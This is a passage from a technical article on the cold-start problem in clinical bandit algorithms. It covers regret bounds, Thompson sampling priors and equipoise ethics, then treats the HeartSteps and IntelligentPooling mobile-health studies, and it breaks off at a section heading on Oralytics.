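# The cold-start problem in clinical bandit systems: new patients, new therapies and ways to make the first decisions safer

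## Why the first decisions of a clinical bandit are risky

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions, records the outcome of that action, and uses it to choose better next time. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can find out which pays best only by playing each one. Medicine has the same problem whenever several treatments exist and nobody knows which works best. *Leveraging Structural Priors and Historical Data for Practical Treatment Personalization* (Mwai, 2025) traces the idea to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who wanted to reduce suffering in drug testing.

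Each treatment is an arm, and the reward is a number that scores its outcome, such as 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery, or the fall in blood pressure. A contextual bandit also receives information, called the context, before it chooses an arm. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019) describes a clinical version in which the context is the patient's medical record. The algorithm sees only the reward of the chosen arm, so if a patient does badly on one drug, nobody learns how that patient would have done on another.

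The algorithm has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an arm to learn about it rather than because it looks best. The need is greatest at a cold start, when the algorithm must choose for a new patient, or about a new therapy, with no relevant outcomes to learn from. In a clinic, the first patients therefore bear the risk of getting a worse treatment while the algorithm learns.

The standard measure of that cost is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm:

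Regret(T) = sum over patients 1 to T of (average reward of the best arm − average reward of the arm given)

If the best drug works in 70% of patients and a patient receives one that works in 40%, regret grows by 0.3, whether or not that patient recovers.

### How the two standard algorithms choose

The obvious rule is to give whichever treatment has done best so far. It fails because a good drug that happens to fail on its first patient may never get a second chance. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms avoid this by scoring each arm optimistically. The common version, UCB1, gives every arm once and from then on computes for each arm

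score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current patient and N is how many patients have had that arm. The arm with the highest score goes to the next patient. The second term is large for arms with few patients, so uncertain arms keep coming back.

The UCB1 algorithm can quickly return to a treatment that failed early. Suppose patient 1 gets drug A and recovers, patient 2 gets drug B and does not, and A then works for every patient who receives it. By patient 7, A has five successes in five patients and scores 1.88, while B has no successes in one patient and scores 1.97, so patient 7 gets B.

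Thompson sampling works with probability distributions instead. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α+β). *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gives the procedure:

1. Start each arm at Beta(1,1), the uniform distribution, under which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. This is the prior.
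2. For each new patient, draw one random success rate from every arm's current distribution.
3. Give the arm with the highest draw.
4. After a success add 1 to that arm's α, and after a failure add 1 to its β. The result is the posterior, from which the next draw comes.

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability, under current beliefs, that it is the best one. In a three-arm example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), these probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the algorithm has effectively dropped the second arm but still explores the third. At the start, when the belief distributions are wide, the choice is nearly random.

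### Adding the patient's characteristics

A contextual bandit needs a formula that links patient, treatment and outcome. The simplest is linear:

reward = φ(x, a)·θ + noise

Here x is what the clinic knows about the patient, a is the treatment, and φ turns the pair into a list of numbers (age, kidney function and so on, with separate entries for each drug). The weights θ are unknown, and the algorithm has to learn them.

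In the Bayesian version the algorithm starts with a normal distribution over θ, with mean m₀ and precision P₀. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a high value means confidence. After n patients, with noise variance σ², the update is

Pₙ = P₀ + (1/σ²) Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

mₙ = Pₙ⁻¹ (P₀m₀ + (1/σ²) Σ φᵢrᵢ)

where φᵢ and rᵢ are the features and reward of patient i. The new precision is the old precision plus the information in the data. The new mean is an average of prior and data, with each weighted by its precision. Thompson sampling draws a θ from this distribution and picks the arm with the best predicted reward. LinUCB, the linear form of UCB, takes the prediction and adds a multiple of √(φᵀPₙ⁻¹φ), which is large for kinds of patient and treatment with little data behind them.

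Suppose earlier evidence suggests that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg, and the designers use this as a prior with the weight of 20 patients. If the first 5 patients show no fall, the estimate drops only to 4 mmHg. After 20 such patients, it is 2.5 mmHg. This slow change protects the first patients from decisions based on noise if the prior is good, but the more weight a bad prior has, the more patients it takes to correct it.

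*Cold-start Problems in Recommendation Systems via Contextual-bandit Algorithms* (Nguyen, Mary and Preux, 2014) uses a form of LinUCB that matches the special case m₀ = 0 and P₀ = the identity matrix. Even a cold algorithm therefore has a prior, though not one that any clinician would recognise. In medical terms, it assumes, with little confidence, that no treatment has any effect on any patient.

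### A new patient, a new therapy, a new system

Nguyen and colleagues were writing about films and music, where the literature distinguishes new users, whose tastes are unknown, from new items, which nobody has rated yet. Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri (2025), in *Prior-informed optimization of treatment recommendation via bandit algorithms*, apply this distinction to unseen patients and novel therapies, and warn that poor first choices in medicine create safety concerns. Clinical practice adds a third case, a system that a hospital has just switched on. Each case lacks different information, so different sources could supply it.

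With a new patient, the algorithm may have a good deal of information about the treatments and their average results, but none about how this person responds to them. Other patients' outcomes help to the extent that the new patient resembles them, and measured features help to the extent that they predict response. However, Mwai notes that standard contextual bandits typically learn their parameters from scratch for each new patient, which prolongs exploration.

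A new therapy creates a different gap in the system's knowledge. The weights for the established drugs may be precise while those for the new drug are still at the prior, and old patient records cannot change them because nobody in those records took the drug. Nguyen and colleagues describe the difficulty of tuning a boost for new items. If the boost is too strong, the system shows them too often, and if it is too weak, the system never shows them even if they are better. Having many new arms makes the problem worse. Cortes (2018), in *Adapting multi-armed bandits policies to contextual bandits scenarios*, points out that most prediction models cannot learn anything about an arm whose recorded outcomes are all the same, for instance all failures. One common fix is to smooth each arm's estimate towards a default value. Cortes observes that with many arms, the algorithm then tries nearly every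 arm once or twice, and rewards stay low until it has been through them all.

A newly installed system has both gaps for every patient and every arm. The obvious remedy is older data, from a previous trial or from health records. Health records carry a risk of confounding, the distortion that arises when something unrecorded influenced both the choice of treatment and the patient's outcome.

### What a guarantee on total regret leaves out

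For Thompson sampling with K arms, T patients and success-or-failure outcomes, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on expected regret of order √(KT ln T). This bound grows more slowly than T, so expected regret per patient shrinks towards zero as T increases. No algorithm can guarantee much better, because every algorithm has expected regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem.

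The regret bound guarantees little for the first patients. With two arms and the constant that the notation hides set to 1, the bound for 10,000 patients is about 430 lost successes, or 4% of patients. For 100 patients it is about 30, and for the first 10 it is nearly 7, which is barely a guarantee. Regret is a sum, so the bound is the same whether the losses are spread evenly or fall on the first few dozen people. In practice they fall mostly on the first patients, because the algorithm explores most then.

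An algorithm without outside knowledge can't avoid this, because it can learn how well B works only by giving B to patients. If it never does, it can't distinguish a 10% success rate for B from a 90% one, and if B is the better treatment, patients will keep getting the worse one indefinitely.

*Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) uses a small example to show that later patients gain more from the learning than the first ones. It takes two therapies with uniform priors and follows the strategy that maximises expected successes over a fixed number of patients. The first patient's chance of success is 1/2 under any strategy, but the second patient's is 7/12 because the first outcome is known. Over 100 patients the average reaches 0.649, close to the 2/3 that would be possible if the true rates were known from the start. Berry concludes that "it is always better to delay getting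 a disease". The strategy also has some patients explore for the benefit of others. If one therapy succeeds and then fails, both therapies have an expected success rate of 1/2 for the third patient, but the best strategy is to use the untried one, purely because its result is more useful for treating later patients.

*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tries to build fairness to early patients into the measure of a bandit's performance. A good average across all patients can hide careless testing of drugs on the first few, so the paper replaces the ordinary average of patients' expected rewards with the geometric mean, which low values reduce much more. If 10 patients have a 10% chance of recovery and 90 have a 90% chance, the ordinary average is 0.82 and the geometric mean is 0.72. The gap between the best arm's expected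 reward and this geometric mean is called Nash regret.

Ordinary UCB can fail completely by this standard. Barman and colleagues built a case with one arm that always succeeds and one that practically never does. UCB gives the useless arm to at least log T of the T patients, which is enough to push Nash regret almost to 1, the worst possible value. The case is extreme because it needs a treatment with a success rate indistinguishable from zero, but it shows that a good total can hide a very poor chance of success for a few patients.

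The algorithm that Barman and colleagues propose to fix this problem still begins by assigning arms uniformly at random. With two arms and 10,000 patients, the formula for the length of that phase gives about 8,250 patients. The formula's constant comes from the proof, and anyone using the method would presumably shorten the phase. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) also uses an initial phase of uniform exploration, and shows that following it with plain UCB gives near-optimal Nash regret.

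*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) tightened the measure further. Earlier guarantees average over hypothetical repetitions of the algorithm, but Ghosh objects that a clinical trial happens only once and each patient gets one treatment. Ghosh's bounds hold with high probability for the single sequence that actually occurs, at the same rate of about √(k/T) for k arms. That algorithm also begins by trying all the arms in turn. Even methods designed with early patients in mind therefore treat those patients without regard to likely benefit. Protecting them requires outside knowledge, because the algorithm starts with no information about which treatment is likely to help.

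### Two therapies and two priors

Suppose doctors know that therapy A succeeds in 70% of patients. Therapy B is new. Thompson sampling gives B to a patient when the success rate it draws for B is above 70%.

That happens with probability 0.30 under a uniform prior on B and 0.025 under a Beta(4,6) prior. The Beta(4,6) prior has a mean of 40% and is what the uniform prior becomes after 3 successes and 5 failures. It might represent disappointing results with a similar drug.

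If B really succeeds in 40% of patients, the Beta(4,6) prior reduces the first patient's expected loss from 0.09 of a success to less than 0.01. But if B succeeds in 90%, the same prior can delay its use. The algorithm's estimate of B doesn't change until a patient takes it, so each patient until then has the same small chance of being given B, and the average number of patients needed to reach the first one on B is 1 divided by that chance.

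| Prior for B | Chance that the first patient gets B | First use of B, on average | Expected loss for the first patient if B succeeds in 40% | Expected successes lost before B's first use if B succeeds in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 0.30 | patient 3 or 4 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Beta(4,6) | 0.025 | about patient 40 | 0.008 | 7.7 |

Averages understate the bad cases. Under the Beta(4,6) prior, there is about an 8% chance that none of the first 100 patients gets B. A first success with B raises the next patient's chance of getting it only from 0.025 to 0.047, compared with a rise from 0.30 to 0.51 under the uniform prior.

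If the prior overestimates B's success rate, the algorithm uses B and the failures soon correct the error. Under the uniform prior, two failures in a row lower the probability of choosing B from 0.30 to 0.027, about where Beta(4,6) began. If the prior underestimates B, few patients get B, so the data that would correct the error are slow to arrive. A partial remedy is to keep the prior's mean but give it less weight. Under Beta(2,3), which also has a mean of 40%, the first patient gets B with probability 0.084, and B is first used at about patient 12.

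### What medicine adds

The first dose a clinical bandit chooses can do permanent damage, whereas a bad film recommendation wastes an evening at most. Bouneffouf and Rish note that too low a starting dose of the blood thinner warfarin can lead to a stroke, and too high a dose can cause internal bleeding. Later gains can offset such a loss in the total regret, but they don't undo the harm to the patient.

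Each patient also provides very few decisions to learn from. The MovieLens film data used by Nguyen and colleagues contain about a million ratings from 6,040 people, or about 166 each. Rheumatoid arthritis has dozens of treatment options, and a patient who tried a new drug every three months would need 41 years to provide as many results. An algorithm that starts by trying every treatment once could take years to get through them with that patient.

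Delayed outcomes add to the risk because more patients are treated before the algorithm has learned anything. The simplest bandit model, as Berry describes it, assumes that each outcome is known before the next patient arrives, but many outcomes take months or years. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, make timely outcomes a condition for adapting a trial at all. If a clinic enrols ten people a month and waits six months for each result, it assigns 60 people using the starting odds. Under the uniform prior, about 18 of them get B, and if B succeeds in only 40%, that means about 5 fewer successes than if all 60 had received A. Under the Beta(4,6) prior, the expected loss is about half a success.

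### The argument from equipoise

One defence of the cold algorithm is that every randomised trial already assigns treatments by chance. The usual justification is equipoise, which *Evidence-based uncertainty* (2026) defines as genuine, rational uncertainty about whether one of the treatments is superior. If experts do not know whether A or B is better, a patient who gets B at random has lost nothing anyone could have foreseen. Berry, a lifelong advocate of adaptive trials, accepted early on that rolling a die for the first few patients might be reasonable. On this view, a bandit's first choices are no worse than those of an ordinary trial, and its later ones are better.

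London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, describes two views of whose uncertainty counts as equipoise. Charles Fried, who introduced the concept, defined it as the individual investigator's uncertainty. Benjamin Freedman widened it to honest disagreement among expert clinicians. London turns Freedman's version into a test for each patient: a treatment may be included in the randomisation only if at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend it for that patient. Otherwise, even a small chance of assigning it is unacceptable.

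A cold algorithm cannot apply that test. The 0.30 in the example follows only from the uniform prior and A's 70%. It would be the same for a promising new drug as for one that specialists gave up on years ago, and the same for a patient with healthy kidneys as for one whose kidneys cannot clear the drug. Equipoise covers only uncertainty that the experts share, and a uniform prior combined with a list of arms that no clinician has checked against the patient leaves out nearly everything those experts know.

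Equipoise doesn't require even odds either. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) replied in *Rejoinder* to the statistician Colin Begg, who had called it unethical to change the odds of assignment as results come in. They argued that expert opinion is rarely evenly divided, at the start of a trial or later, and that if 40% of experts would give a treatment outright, it can't be wrong to give patients some chance of it. London interprets the odds of getting a treatment in such a trial as the chance that a randomly chosen expert would favour it. On that reading, a prior that reflects expert opinion expresses equipoise more faithfully than a uniform one. If one specialist in twenty would choose B today, a probability of 0.30 for B is far too high.

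Scott Saxman, whom London quotes, objects that patients who enter an adaptive study early bear more of the risk than those who enter late. London replies that such criticism wrongly treats the trial as a single decision-maker with a favourite. As long as every arm is one that competent experts would choose for the patient, nobody receives care that the profession would reject. London seems right that early patients are not wronged, but their chances are still worse than those of later patients. The only way to improve those chances is to start with better information.

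Expert opinion can be mistaken. A panel might choose the Beta(4,6) prior in good faith for a drug that in fact helps 90% of patients. The panel would pass London's test, but its prior would keep the drug from about the first forty people who could have had it.

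## HeartSteps: starting new patients from an earlier study and from other patients

If researchers have already tried the same treatment on similar people, they can build the prior from those records instead of from expert opinion. One example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers used data from the app's first study to set the algorithm's prior in the second.

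The app works with a wristband that counts steps. Five times a day, at times the user chooses, it either suggests a short walk or sends nothing, so the bandit has two arms. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. A wrong choice harms the patient far less than a wrong drug would, but people who get too many messages at bad moments may start to ignore them or delete the app.

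In the first study, 37 healthy but sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. At each of five times a day, the software sent a suggestion with probability 0.30. Because the suggestions were sent at random, the data are free of the confounding that affects ordinary health records.

The second study was a 90-day trial in people with stage 1 hypertension (moderately raised blood pressure), in which an algorithm decided when to send suggestions. Each patient had 450 decision times, but the app sends nothing when, for instance, the patient seems to be driving or is already active. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a group of ten participants, only about 23% of the decision times were usable, or roughly 100 per patient. Step counts also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the app. An algorithm that started cold with each patient might need most of the trial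 to find out whether suggestions helped that person.

### Turning the first study into a prior

The HeartSteps algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling. It models the difference that a suggestion makes to the reward as

effect of a suggestion = f(s)·β

where f(s) lists features of the moment and β holds the unknown weights. The app sends the suggestion with the probability, under current beliefs about β, that this effect exceeds a threshold η. The threshold stands for the harm that one more message does to the patient's later responses. It depends on a running count of recent messages, the "dosage", which shrinks by 5% at every decision time and rises by 1 after a message. If η is zero, this is ordinary Thompson sampling with two arms.

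To choose the features, Liao and colleagues tested each candidate separately in a regression on the first study's data and kept those significant at the 5% level. The number of steps in the previous half hour predicted the number in the next but not how much a suggestion helped, so they included it in the model of ordinary walking but not in f(s). f(s) contained the dosage, the patient's location, how much the patient's steps at that time of day had varied over the past week, and how much the patient used the app. The first study had no data on app use, but the team added it because they believed it would matter.

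The team used the same regressions to set the prior for each weight. If a feature was significant, the prior mean was the pooled estimate from all participants. For the standard deviation, the team fitted a separate regression to each of the 37 participants and took the spread of the estimates. This suits a cold start, because uncertainty about a new patient depends on how much people differ as well as on how well the average is known. If a feature was not significant, the team set its mean to zero and halved its standard deviation, so that it would affect decisions only if a new patient's data gave strong evidence for it. App use got a mean of zero and the average standard deviation of the other features.

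The prior is wider than the real differences between people because it is based on the spread of 37 individual estimates. Each estimate came from six weeks of noisy step counts, so the estimates would have varied even if every participant had responded identically.

The team also took the noise variance from the first study and kept it fixed during the second so that erratic step counts could not destabilise the algorithm. The scientific team used its judgement to set limits of 0.1 and 0.8 on the sending probability, which kept the algorithm exploring and made it possible to analyse the data afterwards. The two remaining settings, which control the threshold's time horizon and how fast it adapts, came from simulations of the first study's participants.

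The team later revised the prior, and *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists the values used in the trial. The basic effect of a suggestion has a prior mean of 0.47 and a variance of 4.93, and every other weight in β has a mean of zero. On the logarithmic scale, 0.47 means about 60% more steps, but the standard deviation is 2.2, nearly five times the mean. With the other features and the threshold at zero, the prior probability that a suggestion helps a new patient is therefore only 0.58, compared with 0.50 under a cold prior centred on zero. The first study helped in choosing the algorithm's features and estimating the noise in step counts, but it provided very little information about whether to send the first message.

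Even with this prior, the algorithm made no decisions during a patient's first two weeks. Patients wore only the wristband in the first week. In the second week the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25, and the algorithm used the results to update the prior. Trial designers call such a period a burn-in. If 23% of the 35 decision times that week were usable, a patient received about two suggestions before the algorithm started making decisions.

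### Simulations, a pilot and a check on personalisation

Liao and colleagues first tested the procedure on the original 37 participants. They split the participants into three groups, used two groups to build the prior and choose the other settings, and simulated the algorithm on the third, rotating until every participant had been a test case. They extended the 42 days of records to 90 by repeating randomly chosen days. The algorithm earned a higher total reward than a plain Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of the 37 participants. The average gain was about 30 over 450 decision times, which corresponds to roughly 7% more steps.

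The plain bandit began with a prior built in the same way, so the gain does not measure the value of the warm start. The HeartSteps algorithm added the threshold for later harm and a technique called action-centring. In the reward model, action-centring subtracts the probability of sending a suggestion from the 1 or 0 that records whether one was sent. This keeps the estimated effect of a suggestion sound even if the model of the patient's ordinary walking is wrong. Both additions seem useful, but testing the warm start would require comparing the HeartSteps algorithm with a version that starts from an uninformative prior.

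Eight participants had been in the pilot of the second study for more than a week. Seven of them walked more after the app began sending suggestions than in the first week, and the average increase was 125 steps per half hour. The pilot had no comparison group, and the app also included other components, such as weekly planning and prompts to stop sitting, so we can't attribute the increase to the algorithm.

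Data from two participants showed weaknesses in its design. One averaged 369 steps per half hour before the suggestions and 330 afterwards. The algorithm's estimate of the effect started positive because of the prior and then fell below zero, but the sending probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too high for someone who did not respond. The other participant responded strongly at first and then less from about 10 July, but the sending probability did not start to fall noticeably until 16 July. The threshold was supposed to detect this kind of fatigue, but it reacted too slowly.

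The rule that Ghosh and colleagues describe for the larger trial deals with the first problem. If the estimated probability that the effect exceeds the threshold is 0.5 or less, the app sends a suggestion with probability 0.2. As the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.875, the sending probability rises linearly to its maximum of 0.8. A new patient with an estimate of 0.58 would get a suggestion with probability 0.33, so the algorithm starts cautiously and sends more only if the evidence supports it. The drawback is that a patient for whom suggestions clearly do not work still gets them at one in five usable moments, whereas the original limits allowed one in ten.

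Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether the algorithm had really adapted to the 91 people in this trial. Thompson sampling makes random choices, which produce random data, so the algorithm's estimates for one patient can rise steadily by chance and look like learning. To check for this, they ran the algorithm again, 500 times per patient, on simulated versions of that patient for whom suggestions had no effect, and counted how often equally striking patterns appeared.

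Of the 63 patients with enough usable data, 18 had estimates that favoured the same action on at least 90% of days. About a fifth of the simulated trials produced a count at least that high, so that count could be due to chance. But the estimates favoured sending for 17 of the 18 patients, and none of the 500 simulated trials had that many. The simulations started from the same prior as the real trial, so the prior, which mildly favoured sending, can't explain the result.

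The same method gave mixed results for individual features. For 39 of 60 patients, the estimated benefit consistently depended on how much their recent step counts had varied, and for 7 of 12 it depended on location. Both counts were higher than in any simulated trial. For app use, the count was 4 of 43, fewer than occurred by chance alone. The team had included app use on a hunch, with no data from the first study, and the trial gave no evidence that it helped the algorithm personalise.

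These results are good evidence that the algorithm learned something about many patients, provided that its linear model of the reward is roughly right. To find out whether the patients walked more as a result, a trial would have to compare them with people who received suggestions at random.

### How much to borrow from other patients

In this version of HeartSteps, each patient had a separate copy of the algorithm. The fiftieth patient would start from the same prior as the first, even though 49 people with hypertension had already used the app. Liao and colleagues suggested pooling patients' data as a next step, and Tomkins and colleagues built an algorithm to do it.

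Full pooling fits one model to everybody, as the Oralytics trial in the next section did. It learns fast, but it treats a patient who hates reminders like one who depends on them. With no pooling, the algorithm can adapt to each patient but learns very slowly. IntelligentPooling lies in between. It writes the weights of patient i as

wᵢ = w_pop + uᵢ

where w_pop is the population value and uᵢ is the patient's personal deviation from it. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model.

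A case with a single weight shows how the borrowing works. Suppose the population value μ is known, patients' true values vary around it with variance v, and each observation of a patient has noise variance s. Before any data, the best guess for a new patient is μ, with precision 1/v. After n observations with average ȳ, the data have precision n/s. The posterior mean weights each by its precision:

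estimate = (μ/v + nȳ/s) / (1/v + n/s) = (s·μ + n·v·ȳ) / (n·v + s)

The weight on the patient's own data is therefore n·v/(n·v + s). It starts at zero and reaches one half when n = s/v, which is nine observations if v = 1 and s = 9. The table shows the effect of v when s = 9.

| Observations of the patient | Weight if patients differ little (v = 0.1) | Weight if v = 1 | Weight if patients differ a lot (v = 4) |
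|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

If μ, v and s are correct, partial pooling also gives a smaller expected error than using either the population value or the patient's own average alone. With v = 1 and s = 9, the population value has an average squared error of 1, however long the patient stays. The patient's own average has an error of 9 after one observation and 1 after nine. The weighted estimate has an error of 0.9 after one observation and 0.5 after nine.

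In practice nobody knows the population value, and the algorithm has to learn it from the other patients. Tomkins and colleagues work out the formula for two patients. If one of them is new and has no data, that patient's starting estimate is γ times the estimate for the other, where

γ = a/(a + v)

and a is the variance of the prior on the population value, which here has a mean of zero. Suppose a = 1, v = 1 and s = 9, and the earlier patient has 36 observations with an average effect of 2. The estimate for that patient is 1.78, and the new patient starts at half of it, 0.89. If patients hardly differ, γ is close to 1 and both get about 1.6. If v is 9, the new patient starts at only 0.2, because one person's response then tells the algorithm little about the next person's.

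The algorithm also estimates v and s from the data, a method known as empirical Bayes. At regular intervals, it chooses the values that make all the rewards seen so far most probable. If patients' average responses differ by more than noise can explain, the estimate of v rises and the algorithm borrows less. The designers therefore don't have to guess these values in advance, which would be hard. The method helps little with the first few patients, because two or three people provide almost no information about how much people differ.

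### IntelligentPooling in simulation and in patients

Tomkins and colleagues tested the method in a simulator built from the first HeartSteps study. Each simulated trial had 32 users who joined over several weeks and stayed for ten weeks. The researchers ran 50 trials in each of three settings. In the first, all users responded alike, in the second they fell into two groups, and in the third their responses varied smoothly. In an earlier version of the paper, *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020), Tomkins, Liao and colleagues reported 26% lower regret than state-of-the-art methods, averaged across the simulated populations.

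In the two-group setting, the simulated app chose between a walking suggestion and a shorter message about sitting less. The walking suggestion was better in 75% of situations for the first group and in 25% for the second.

| Method | Walking suggestions, first group | Walking suggestions, second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Full pooling | 49% | 46% | 3 points |
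| No pooling | 65% | 49% | 16 points |
| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% | 22 points |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% | 23 points |

Full pooling barely separated the groups. IntelligentPooling separated them best, but the difference was still less than half of the ideal. Gang of Bandits, an older method that shares data along a network of similar users, did almost as well here, but the researchers had to give it an imperfect map of user similarity, which a clinic wouldn't normally have. The two-group setting is also difficult for any method that starts newcomers at the population average, because the average describes neither group. An alternative is to work out a new patient's type, as in the Alzheimer's case later on.

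Tomkins and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order dN√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for N users, d features and T decisions in total. For a given T, this bound grows in proportion to the number of users, so it adds little to the case for pooling, and the evidence that pooling helps has to come from experiments.

The live test was part of the second HeartSteps trial. The first ten patients used separate algorithms, and the next ten used IntelligentPooling, which learned from all twenty. When the first of the pooled patients joined, the earlier ten had contributed a total of 107 usable data points. Because there were so few patients, the researchers allowed only two of the weights to differ between them.

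The system ran reliably for the full 90 days and sent few messages, about one every five days per patient. The average log step count was 4.47 in the half hour after a suggestion and 3.65 when the app sent none. This is more than twice as many steps, but it doesn't estimate the suggestions' effect, because the algorithm was more likely to send them when it predicted a good response, and people may have walked anyway at those times.

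Comparing what the three methods would have learned from the same data is more useful. Without pooling, the estimates hardly moved from the prior. With pooling, they moved much faster and still differed between patients. For one patient there was little sign that suggestions helped, and full pooling might have sent that person too many. In the earlier version of the paper, the gap between the sending probabilities under partial and full pooling tended to grow with the amount of data from a patient (correlation 0.56), but with ten patients this is weak evidence (p < 0.1). Tomkins and colleagues do not claim any improvement in health.

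By adding the method after ten patients, the researchers skipped the stage at which it has nobody to learn from. They acknowledge that the first group in a study will always be at a disadvantage because the method has less data from other patients to draw on than it does for the last group. In one of their simulations, users tired of the messages, and from the seventh week messages did more harm than good. In the tenth week, a version of IntelligentPooling that allows responses to change over time still sent messages to the first group of users at 30% of decision times, compared with 6% for the last group to join. Data sharing can't explain all of that difference, because the figure also fell, from 76% to 59%, for the method that shares no data between users. Even so, the last group benefited from what the algorithm had learned by sending the first group too many messages.

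Later algorithms extend the same model. reBandit, built for an app that helps young adults cut down on cannabis, combines personal deviations with informative priors. In simulations, its advantage over simpler algorithms grew the more users differed from one another. RoME lets the deviations change over time, links similar users, and uses flexible machine-learning models to predict what would happen without a message.

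### Other ways to reuse earlier data

Zhu and Liao (2017), in *Effective Warm Start for the Online Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning based mHealth Intervention*, used a cruder way to reuse earlier data. In their method, a "critic" estimates how good each action is in each situation, and an "actor" uses those estimates to adjust the decision rule. A new user starts with the decision rule from the earlier study. The method also keeps that study's data, 40 people with 42 decisions each, but counts all 1,680 records as a single observation. The old data therefore have half the weight after the new user's first decision and a tenth after the ninth.

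This assumes that s/v = 1 in the formula above, meaning that the differences between people are as large as the noise in one observation. If step counts are much noisier than that, the method discards good information within days. An algorithm that estimates v and s from the data avoids this problem.

Zhu and Liao compared their method with the usual practice of making the first five or ten decisions at random. In simulations with 50 new users, averaged over several settings, their method gained about 68 steps over the better of these two alternatives after 30 decisions and 70 after 50, or roughly 5%. The gain was smaller for the contextual bandit, which ignores later effects, at 18 steps after 30 decisions and 29 after 50. The researchers drew the old and new users from the same distribution, so these gains assume that the earlier study was a fair guide to the new users.

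In *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (2021), Wang, Sporrel and colleagues drew on the largest body of earlier data, records of about 440,000 runs by more than 10,000 people over four years. They picked out people who had struggled to keep running and worked out when and in what weather these people tended to start a run. They then used a simulation based on those habits to train a first reminder policy for PAUL, a Dutch exercise app they tested in late 2019. The policy decided every hour between 8:00 and 20:00 whether to send a reminder, with a maximum of 14 a week.

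Seven participants used the app for three weeks without these reminders and one week with them. The policy did not adapt during that week, so the study tested only the borrowed knowledge. Participants clicked on 18 of the 79 reminders, or 23%. The 83.3% in the abstract is the share of those clicks that came within 50 minutes. Participants exercised six times in the reminder week, slightly more than the average of 4.7 times a week over the previous three weeks (14 times in total).

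Wang and colleagues also report that four of the six sessions began within five hours of a reminder. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each participant got about 11 reminders, and 11 five-hour periods could cover up to two thirds of the 84 hours in which the app was active. About four of the six sessions would then fall within those periods even if the reminders had no effect.

A bigger problem is that the 440,000 runs show when people run without being asked, whereas the app needed data on when a reminder would make somebody run who otherwise wouldn't. Those may be different moments, since a person who always runs at seven on Saturday needs no reminder then. The first HeartSteps study had only 37 participants, but it sent suggestions at random and recorded what happened with and without them. Such data are probably more useful for choosing a first treatment than a far larger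 set of records that doesn't include the treatment.

### When the earlier participants differ from the new ones

The first HeartSteps study recruited healthy adults and the second recruited patients with hypertension. These patients might respond more strongly because they have a medical reason to walk, or less strongly because they are older or less fit. Ghosh and colleagues expect some drift of this kind between successive trials. The simulations by Liao and colleagues were an easier test, because the test participants came from the same study that was used to build the prior.

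The partial pooling formula shows roughly how long such an error lasts. If the prior mean is wrong, the share of the error that remains after n observations is s/(n·v + s). With v = 1 and s = 9, half the error remains after nine observations and a fifth after 36.

The correction is slower in an app that rarely sends messages. The algorithm estimates the effect of a suggestion by comparing moments with and without one, and with action-centring, a decision made with sending probability p contributes only p(1 − p) of a full observation. At p = 0.2, the roughly 100 usable decisions in a 90-day trial are equivalent to about 16 full observations. With the same illustrative values for v and s, 36% of the original error would remain on the last day.

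HeartSteps has some protection against this. Its prior for the basic effect has a large variance, which made it almost useless for the first message but also makes it easy to correct. The minimum sending probability also helps if the prior is too pessimistic. With about one usable moment a day, the first suggestion arrives after nine days on average if the minimum is 0.1, and after four if it is 0.2. A pessimistic prior therefore can't shut the treatment out for long, the way it shut out therapy B in the earlier example. HeartSteps can use such a minimum because an unwanted message does little harm, whereas a clinic couldn't give every patient a one-in-five chance of a drug it believed to be inferior.

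The fixed noise variance is a weaker point. If the patients' step counts vary more than the healthy volunteers' did, the algorithm will treat noise as evidence and change its estimates too quickly. The difference in length between the studies is another weaker point. The first study ended after 42 days, and suggestions had less and less effect as it went on. It contained no information about days 43 to 90, and repeating earlier days in a simulation could not supply any.

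Pooling can correct a mismatch that separate algorithms can't, because it moves the starting point for later patients. Suppose again that a, v and s are 1, 1 and 9, and that every patient contributes nine observations. Each patient's average then varies around the true population value with variance v + s/9 = 2, and after M patients their data have a weight of M/(M + 2) in the estimate of that value. This weight is 0.83 after ten patients, so the eleventh starts with only a sixth of the error that the old study introduced. With separate algorithms, the eleventh would start with all of it. The speed of the correction depends on a, which reflects how far the designers think the new population might be from the old one. If they are too sure of the old study and set a to 0.1, ten patients correct only a third of the error.

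## Oralytics and LowSalt4Life 2: a shared policy and a delayed start

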